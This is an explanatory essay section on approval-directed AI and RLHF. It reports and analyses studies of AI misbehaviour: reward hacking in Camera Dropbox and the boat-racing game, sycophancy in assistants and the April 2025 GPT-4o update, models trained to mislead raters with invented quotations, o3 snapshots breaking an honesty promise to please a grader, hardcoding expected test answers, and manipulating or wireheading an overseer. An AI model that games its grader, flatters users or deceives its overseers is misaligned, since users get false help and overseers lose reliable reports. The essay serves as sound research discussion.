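### Learned approval in the gridworld

The approval in Camera Dropbox was close to ideal because the team calculated it from an agent that already behaved as intended. Chat developers have no such agent, so they must learn approval from examples. In an independent study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test what happens when approval is learned.

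Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team released, without repeating the full training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

For the new runs, Heath replaced the ideal approval with two simple learned models. One predicted the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of hacking. Heath used the difference between the two as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

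This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most of the new results each came from a single run. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result does suggest that the practical difficulty may be getting good advice about the future from the overseer, since a short-horizon agent has nothing else to learn from.

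### Fooling a rater's imagination

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose objections Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that this difficulty would be severe. Ordinary reinforcement learning only requires people to recognise a win, but training AlphaGo on foresight ratings would have required someone to understand the merits of each move before the program did. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

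Ngo also doubted that the short horizon buys any safety in return. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is a reward that leads an agent with a full horizon to the same behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation after the action. Take the earlier user with a question about rental income, and suppose a far-sighted Hugh rates asking for the country 0.8 and guessing it 0.4. The best possible next reply would rate 0.9 after the question and 0.3 after the guess. With no discount, the formula gives a reward of −0.1 for asking and 0.1 for guessing. Adding the next reply brings the totals back to 0.8 and 0.4, so an agent that plans ahead also asks.

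Defenders of short-horizon training replied that such a reward exists only because someone has already judged each action well. Without such judgments, people write simpler rewards, and small errors in those can have large effects. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person asked to approve each turn would not have approved the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching closely enough to withhold approval could also have given a negative reward.

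Ngo's most distinctive objection is that an overseer who rates actions by looking ahead can be manipulated by their own predictions. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph too short to manipulate anyone, but plan for the novel to contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the overseer has to predict the paragraphs that would follow. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, comes to like the plan and rates the first paragraph more highly.

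An overseer could avoid being exposed to propaganda through its predictions by predicting less detail, but Ngo thought this would also make the agent less capable. An overseer supervising the building of a rocket must foresee why a particular bolt will matter months later, or the agent will never get credit for making it. Ngo saw no reason to expect that predictions good enough for building rockets would be too vague to contain propaganda.

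The main reply was that the overseer should be more capable than the agent, as in amplification, and so could recognise the propaganda. Ngo accepted that this depended largely on how amplification works in practice. Another reply was that a dangerous plan would need many independent judgements to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo didn't think the judgements were independent, because the overseer judges every action by whether it leads to the same result.

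One defender suggested letting the agent finish and then rating each action in light of the whole attempt. Ngo objected that an overseer fooled by the attempt would reward every step of it, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The later loan experiment supports Ngo's objection. The prediction market in MONA's ranking also closely resembles the imagined novel, because traders who foresee a successful hack would raise the approval of its first step.

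These objections are strongest when the overseer puts a lot of effort into predicting the consequences of a capable agent's long plans. A contractor comparing two answers about opportunity cost does little such prediction. The risk in that case is that the answers themselves mislead the contractor, and a ban on hindsight doesn't reduce that risk.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual responses, because the whole hack fits into one step. They recommend combining it with methods that help people evaluate single steps, and making steps no larger than people can judge accurately. InstructGPT's training already had a horizon of one step and used ratings given before a response had any consequences, so applying MONA would have changed almost nothing and would have left any reward for flattery in place.

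## Whose judgement the rating records

A single response can mislead the person who rates it, so neither a short horizon nor a ban on hindsight removes the reward for flattery. The remaining test is the quality of the rater's judgement. Christiano's agent aims for its overseer's considered rating, whereas RLHF trains a model to score highly on a prediction of the ratings people actually gave, so the result depends on who those people were and what they knew.

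### The contractors who rated InstructGPT

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Ouyang and colleagues had done the same flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time. Nineteen of the contractors later answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

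For each prompt, a contractor scored every response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked the responses, and the reward model was trained only on these rankings.

The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, having postponed the difficult question of when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers therefore knew that the training ratings departed from their own considered view.

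Contractors also had to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Any two contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%, so the screening probably doesn't explain the figure. People choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and each contractor finds it independently with probability $p$. Then

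$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726$$

and $p$ is about 0.84. On this reading the contractors were fairly good judges who made mistakes. They may instead have wanted different things from a response, and the training data can't show which, because to save money only one contractor judged most comparisons.

### What Hugh has and the contractors lacked

| | Hugh in the 2014 proposal | InstructGPT's contractors |
|---|---|---|
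| Time | A few hours for one action, or far longer | Ranked four to nine responses as one task among many |
| Help | Powerful computers, many assistants, advice from Arthur | Written instructions and a chat room with the researchers |
| Knowledge | Understands the situation and, ideally, Arthur's reasoning | Saw the prompt and the responses, but not how the customer would use them |
| Relation to the work | Arthur acts for him | Rated answers to other people's requests |

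By Christiano's two-box argument, the gap in knowledge matters more than the gap in time. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. The contractors could not have learned this by spending more time on each response.

Hugh's rating and the reward model's score are both hypothetical, a similarity the table leaves out. The score predicts what a contractor would choose on prompts that no contractor has seen. But with the version of Arthur that understands ordinary language, a programmer can ask what Hugh would say after several hours of thought. A reward model extrapolates from verdicts that contractors gave under working conditions, so by default it predicts what they would say under those same conditions.

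### A choice that may belong to nobody

Hugh is one person, or one person with assistants. A reward model learns from many people at once and gives each response a single score. Its loss is smallest when the predicted probability that a person prefers response A to response B equals the share of raters who prefer A. If that share is $q$, the scores should differ by

$$s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose three contractors rank three explanations of opportunity cost:

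| Contractor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition | Example | Essay |
| 2 | Example | Essay | Definition |
| 3 | Essay | Definition | Example |

Two of the three contractors prefer the definition to the example, two prefer the example to the essay, and two prefer the essay to the definition. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because they form a cycle. The best-fitting reward model gives all three explanations the same score, even though every contractor has a clear favourite.

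Pooling also loses the strength of people's opinions. If 60% of raters find a joke slightly funnier than the alternative and 40% find it degrading, the formula puts the joke ahead by 0.41, exactly as it would if the 40% had merely been bored. The naive ratings that sent Arthur across the bridge had the same fault, because the numbers did not reflect the stakes. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

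A committee could still serve as an overseer. Hugh may consult assistants who disagree, hear their reasons and reach a view he would defend. InstructGPT's contractors never had to settle their differences, because the training procedure averaged them. The averaging may have distorted the ratings little within so small a group. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on.

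The larger problem is whose preferences the contractors represented. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases, and customers supplied most of the prompts. Many of those customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. A contractor had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone. Customers may also want things their own users don't, such as a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone.

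Developers can also tune a model specifically for the people who rate it. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes how Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. The version Meta entered was an experimental one tuned for those voters, and it gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released ranked far lower.

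### Approval for agreeing

If raters reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings should learn to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this on five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

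To see whether human ratings were responsible, the team took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model then used those differences to predict which response the rater had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6%.

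In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and the team compared a persuasive response that agreed with one that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the agreeing responses weren't flattering them. They had no internet access and couldn't always tell which argument was true.

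The reward model selected more truthful responses when the team began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. So the reward model could judge truth better than its ordinary scores suggested, and adding the exchange brought out some of that ability, much as rewording the question to Arthur gives Arthur a better overseer.

Sharma and colleagues were careful about what causes sycophancy. They found that some was present before reinforcement learning began, and that selecting responses with Claude 2's ordinary reward model made some kinds rarer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, which is another reason for caution. Their team at Meta had an AI grader judge both the user's claim and how far each response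 agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of test items.

| Source of ratings | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: visitors rating answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
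| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. Overall the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But when users were wrong about moral and personal matters, Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured responses that agreed with them more, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured responses that agreed less. Approval of the same kind of answer therefore varies with who is rating and what they have been asked to do. A considered rating should depend less on these things.

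Weak preferences can still have large effects because training amplifies them. Leaving aside the term for ordinary text, a policy that perfectly maximised the RLHF objective would give each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. If an honest and a flattering response start out equally likely, and raters prefer the flattering one only 52.5% of the time, their scores differ by 0.1. The optimal policy would then make the flattering response $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the honest one. Real training stops well short of this, and a response's other qualities also affect its score, but a weak preference in the data may still produce a strong tendency in the model.

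### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also approve of something because they miss the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. They recruited people to judge answers to 250 questions of each kind. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code.

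The team trained the story model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. No large set of human ratings existed for the programs, so the team rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. Their evaluators checked programs in a similar way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average in a pilot study.

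| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

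The models' accuracy hardly changed. After training, the story model backed its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, 558 seconds against 540, so they had not become careless.

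In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the story experiment, which weaken what looks like strong evidence that hurried approval differs from considered approval. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. The model being trained received fewer than 500 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, and in more than 85% of cases the shortened text did not contain enough information to settle the question. Under these conditions, training can teach a model only to make its answers sound right.

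Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer Llama model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original study's first author defended withholding the text, pointing out that human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either. The critics replied that those judges had other aids.

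They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose prompts were cut short in about a third of cases. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. So the size of Wen and colleagues' effect on stories is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Together, the two studies support Christiano's view of what an overseer needs. In both, the general reward model was trained on the same kind of casual votes, and it became a much better guide once it had access to the text it was scoring.

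### GPT-4o in April 2025

The clearest case in a deployed product involved a different kind of rater. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

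The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve.

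Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics look good.

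With the thumbs data, the rater was also the person being served, which removed one of the main differences between Hugh and a contractor. The result was still worse, probably because a click records a reaction to one message. The expert testers were much closer to Hugh because they spent a long time with each model and knew OpenAI's written standards well, but their more considered judgement counted for less than a large number of quick ones.

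### Whether weak overseers were part of the plan

A defender of the approval-directed reading can answer that none of this would have surprised Christiano, who planned in the Arbital post to start with simple overseers and strengthen them. A contractor ranking answers from GPT-3 could be the first overseer in that series. Christiano also expected a careless overseer's mistakes to be mild and easy to notice, and OpenAI noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update and reversed it within days.

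This is a good reply for InstructGPT. Its raters' judgement was shallow, but Christiano left the amount of consideration open, and for most requests they could probably tell a good answer from a bad one. The reply is weaker for later models, because the plan required the simple overseers to approve of moving to better ones and to be able to recognise an improvement. In April 2025 the users who tested GPT-4o approved of a change for the worse. Christiano also expected people to notice a mistake quickly unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. But an invented statistic can hide a mistake from a rater who never meant to approve of concealment. It also differs from the half-hearted work Christiano expected an apathetic Hugh to get from Arthur.

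Developers did strengthen the raters' position, but mostly by means other than the planned amplification, in which a person stays in charge and consults AI assistants. Wen and colleagues list several forms this help could take, including models that criticise an answer, write test cases for a program or debate each other in front of the rater. In 2024 they found that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, and they urged developers to deploy them at scale. Sharma and colleagues had also called for methods that go beyond unaided ratings by non-experts. Both appeals suggest that such help was not yet routine.

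Some training went further and replaced the human rater with a model. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness but AI judgements of harmlessness. The 2014 proposal doesn't rule this out, since Christiano thought Arthur might one day oversee its own successor. But he wanted each overseer to have good reason to trust the next, and using an AI judge doesn't by itself meet that condition.

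Written principles come closest to considered judgement in one respect, because people can work on them for months and then apply them to millions of responses. By 2025 OpenAI was using its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, as one of many considerations in its rewards. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out, but the combined rewards still favoured a sycophantic model.

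A judge must also interpret the principle, and AI judges can do this badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that might lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic responses and selected 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They wrote two sets of grading criteria for each value, one emphasising it and one suppressing it, and trained a small Llama model on each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressed versions. The effect was modest even though the team had selected values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved the model in either direction.

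## Whether the model consults predicted approval when it acts

Better raters and clearer principles improve the ratings, but even perfect ratings would not by themselves make a chat model approval-directed in the original 2014 sense. Christiano's agent uses an estimate of the overseer's rating to choose its actions. RLHF uses ratings during training to change the policy's parameters, and the developer then normally releases the policy without the reward model.

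When someone asks the finished model about opportunity cost, it doesn't list possible responses, predict how anyone would rate them and choose the best one. Suppose contractors liked bullet points during training, and the developer later learns that the contractors find them tiresome on reflection. Arthur would revise its estimate of their ratings on hearing this and stop using bullet points. The chat model would go on using them until the developer retrained it or told it to stop.

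Behaviour alone may not reveal the difference, because ratings leave a precise trace in a policy. Take the ideal policy that perfectly maximises the RLHF objective. For any two responses $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$, its probabilities satisfy

$$r_\theta(x,A)-r_\theta(x,B)=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(A\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(B\mid x)}\right]$$

If the two responses started out equally likely, training made $A$ 148 times as likely as $B$, and $\beta$ is 0.02, then the reward model must have scored $A$ about 0.1 higher. An outsider could therefore infer differences in score from how likely the policy is to give each response. The policy itself need not calculate any scores, just as someone who says "thank you" automatically need not work out each time whether it will please.

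### TAMER

Six years before Christiano's post, the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a framework for agents that did have approval in their decision rule. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a TAMER agent learns only from a human trainer's reward, by modelling that reward directly.

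The trainer watches the agent and reacts to what it does. From these reactions the agent learns a function $\hat R_H(s,a)$, which predicts the reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in situation $s$. People react a moment late, so the method also estimates how long the delay is likely to have been. According to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), the original framework used the learned reward function itself to select actions:

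$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\hat R_H(s,a)$$

This is Arthur's rule, except that it uses a trainer's quick reaction in place of Hugh's considered rating. If the agent predicts a reward of 0.7 for moving left and 0.2 for moving right, it moves left.

The 2019 work then changed how the agent chooses actions. The agent uses the predicted rewards to calculate how much human reward each action will lead to in the long run, and takes the action with the largest total. The trainer and the predictions can stay the same, but the agent can now choose an action that gets disapproval in this step because it leads to more approval later, which Christiano's definition excludes.

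*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to inputs as complicated as an Atari screen. Nine people first played two games of Bowling and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each then trained an agent for 15 minutes. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score, presumably because it is easier to recognise a good throw than to make one. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that an approval-directed agent can be useful even with an ordinary overseer, though a bowling throw is far easier to judge than most things people ask of a chat model.

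TAMER can apply its rule because an Atari joystick offers only a handful of actions. A chat model has about $10^{4505}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no developer could score them all.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can score a few of them, however. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the software returns the response with the highest score:

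$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r_\theta(x,y)$$

Suppose $n$ is 4 and the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost.

| Response | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| A definition with a worked example | 1.1 |
| A bare textbook definition | 0.8 |
| A long essay on the history of the idea | 0.3 |
| An answer that confuses opportunity cost with price | −0.4 |

The user sees the definition with the worked example. Picking one of the four at random would give an average score of 0.45. The policy's parameters don't change, so the improvement comes entirely from consulting the reward model at the moment of choice. If the developer replaced the reward model, the system's choices could change immediately.

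OpenAI used this method in 2021 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The strongest version had learned to imitate human demonstrations. For each question, it wrote 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model trained on human comparisons scored highest. OpenAI used no reinforcement learning on that version, so people's comparisons affected its answers only through the final choice. In InstructGPT, which came soon after, the comparisons instead shaped the policy, and the reward model was not used when customers ran InstructGPT.

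| System | What predicts ratings at the time of acting | How the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | An estimate of Hugh's considered rating | Takes the highest-rated available action |
| Original TAMER | A learned model of the trainer's reward | Takes the action with the highest prediction |
| Best-of-n | The reward model | Returns the highest-scoring of n responses |
| An RLHF policy on its own | No separate predictor | Samples from probabilities that past ratings adjusted |

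Best-of-$n$ satisfies the decision rule and has a horizon of one response, but it lacks the considered rating. A developer could get closer by asking a capable language model how a well-informed overseer would rate each of the four responses after a few hours of thought. This would be very close to the easy case in Christiano's post. Whether the result counted as approval-directed would depend on how well the model could predict those ratings.

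A small $n$ also restores some of the protection that a large set of actions removes. Suppose one response in a thousand is misleading in a way that earns the top score. The software will return such a response whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 0.4% of the time with four samples and 6.2% of the time with 64.

### The warning about black-box search

An ordinary chat model could still meet Christiano's requirement if training had built an estimate of approval inside the network. The 2014 post on Arbital gives a reason not to count on this. Christiano imagined a search that treats possible agents as black boxes, tests how they behave and keeps the ones that do well. He thought the search might eventually find an agent as intelligent as a person, but would give "very crude control over how that intelligence was applied".

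Christiano gave three reasons why selecting for approval-directed behaviour would be hard:

1. There is very little data on what people approve of.
2. The searcher has no control over what goes on inside the agent. He expected the inside to be optimised for a particular goal, which is to maximise whatever measure of "approval-directedness" guided the search.
3. An agent that maximises reported approval in the test cases may not do so elsewhere. People are the product of selection for reproductive fitness, and they don't reliably maximise it.

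He added that the first reason, and especially the third, would also be problems for anyone trying to select for a particular goal. He found this kind of search worrying in any case but thought it was, fortunately, unlikely. He thought developers were more likely to use such a search to produce components of a larger system, such as a network that identifies objects.

Chat training resembles this search in some ways. Contractors see only what the model writes, and nobody specifies the reasoning that should produce it. The trained network is also nearly the whole system. But gradient descent calculates how each parameter contributed to the score and adjusts it slightly, whereas the search tries out complete agents and discards the failures. Chat training also starts from a model that already imitates human text, and RLHF penalises the policy for moving far from it. The training procedure therefore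 uses all of the network's internal workings, even though they are opaque to the people running it.

InstructGPT showed that the shortage of data mattered least. The second reason is weaker for chat models than for the search Christiano imagined, because a policy that stays near a model of human writing cannot as easily acquire a strange goal. His third reason applies in full, because high ratings on 31,000 prompts are compatible with many decision rules besides estimating an overseer's considered rating. Christiano later wrote that gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents. That withdrew his claim that it was impossible, but it is no reason to think ordinary RLHF does so.

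### Reward as a target and reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues against the widespread assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner also draws the comparison with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. Selecting agents for high reward therefore can't guarantee that they will aim at reward.

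Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely. In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing things like the rubbish and the bin, so the button press strengthens the routines for recognising rubbish and putting it away, with no particular tendency to strengthen thoughts about the button. If the bin is the only red object in the room, the training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for earning reward.

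In RLHF, this means a high score for a clear explanation strengthens whatever produced the explanation, such as a habit of giving an example. The policy has no access to the reward model while it writes, and it can learn to write what contractors like without learning to predict their approval. If Turner is right, the argument for expecting fewer models that pursue reward is also a reason to think that training on approval is less likely to produce an agent guided by approval.

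Turner has since limited the essay's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly according to reward, including the one that trained InstructGPT. He also admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. The omission matters because a language model has read a great deal about reward, raters and AI training before its first comparison, while a robot that begins with no knowledge can hardly have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner later gave up the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would arrive too late to matter, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

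Some critics reject more of the essay. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports the independent writer Gwern Branwen's view that reward really is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest cases are systems that plan with an explicit reward function, since they compare actions by predicted reward. Best-of-$n$ is a simple relative of these systems, but an ordinary RLHF policy does not obviously work this way.

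Much of the dispute comes from confusing the target of the training algorithm with the target of the trained policy. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that the two can differ in an agent whose training has stopped. Feedback shaped what the agent does, but after deployment the agent chooses actions without learning from feedback. RLHF therefore maximises predicted approval, but whether a chat model does is still an open question.

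### An experiment with beliefs about the grader

An agent that consults a predicted rating should act differently when its beliefs about the rater change, so experiments can test whether a model does this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

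They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the job. The team used training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

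The models were snapshots from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

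The late snapshot also followed the grader on morally unimportant choices, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training continued.

This is good evidence that a trained language model can acquire something like Arthur's rule without anyone programming it in. It is much weaker evidence about chat models trained by RLHF, because OpenAI's run rewarded capability and the grader in the documents was automated. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on habits that satisfy users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after outcome-based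 training, and found no such effect.

A model that consults predicted approval may behave well or badly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that notices it could pass some tests by writing the expected answers into its program. It writes the program properly if it predicts that a grader would catch the trick, and cheats if it predicts that the trick will score well. The boat that circled endlessly for points also earned reward in an unintended way, but it had no concept of a grader whose verdict it could predict. Reward hacking is therefore poor evidence of whether a model consults predicted approval.

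The late o3 snapshot is a poor match for Arthur. It seems to have looked for actions that would earn a high score from the grader, whereas Arthur chooses actions by estimating what an overseer would think of them after considering them at length. An agent guided by the score has a reason to fool the grader whenever it can.

### Where the overseer's judgement belongs

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) connects this difference with wireheading, in which an agent gets its reward by interfering with the reward's source instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demski distinguishes an easy form of the problem from a hard one, and Byrnes presents the two as parallel cases.

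| What the agent maximises | How this goes wrong | What removes the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The future output of a utility function | The agent edits the function so that it gives high values | The agent judges its plans by the function it has now |
| The future output of a human evaluation | The agent deceives or manipulates the person | The agent judges its plans by the person's judgement now |

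In the easy case, an agent considers a plan to rewrite its own utility function. The rewritten function would give the result an excellent score, but if the agent compares plans using its present function, the plan scores badly because it produces nothing that function scores highly. Demski sees approval-directed agents as comparing plans in the same way, with a human's present judgment in place of the utility function, which is why they would reject a plan to brainwash the overseer.

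The overseer's judgement therefore has to be part of how the agent evaluates its plans, not just something in the outside world that the agent can influence. Byrnes thinks human pride works somewhat like this. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest because he admires somebody who prizes honesty. Alex would love this person's praise and might be able to win it with a clever lie about how honest he is. But as soon as he thinks of the lie, he imagines the person being appalled, so he rejects it, even though the real person would never find out.

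Demski mentioned two difficulties with this, and Byrnes develops both. The first is that a real person can't evaluate all the agent's plans. Someone going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, and Byrnes estimates that a powerful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. People also may not understand the terms in which the plans are expressed. The agent therefore has to use a learned substitute for the overseer, which may be wrong.

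More examples might not fix this, for a reason Demski gives in discussing another problem. A system trained to recognise successful bridge-building from examples people have labelled might learn what a bridge is, or it might learn "whatever the people labelled as bridge-building". The second idea fits the examples at least as well, and better wherever the people made mistakes. No further label can rule it out, because every label agrees with it. Similarly, for a model trained to predict approval, "what contractors chose" will always fit the comparisons at least as well as "what contractors would endorse after long thought". Demski tentatively suggests that people also give feedback on the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying made-up cases in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its hypotheses in terms people can follow, which is also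 a hard problem.

Byrnes's second difficulty is that an agent becomes less capable when it uses an imitation of its overseer to evaluate plans. If the overseer stays outside and rates results, the agent can use ideas the overseer has never heard of, but the imitation can't usefully evaluate a plan the overseer wouldn't understand. Byrnes gives the example of an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology that considers a plan full of physics unfamiliar to its overseer. Christiano meant amplification to solve this problem, but Byrnes doesn't believe it would, and he says he has no solution of his own. A reader of his post also worried that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good.

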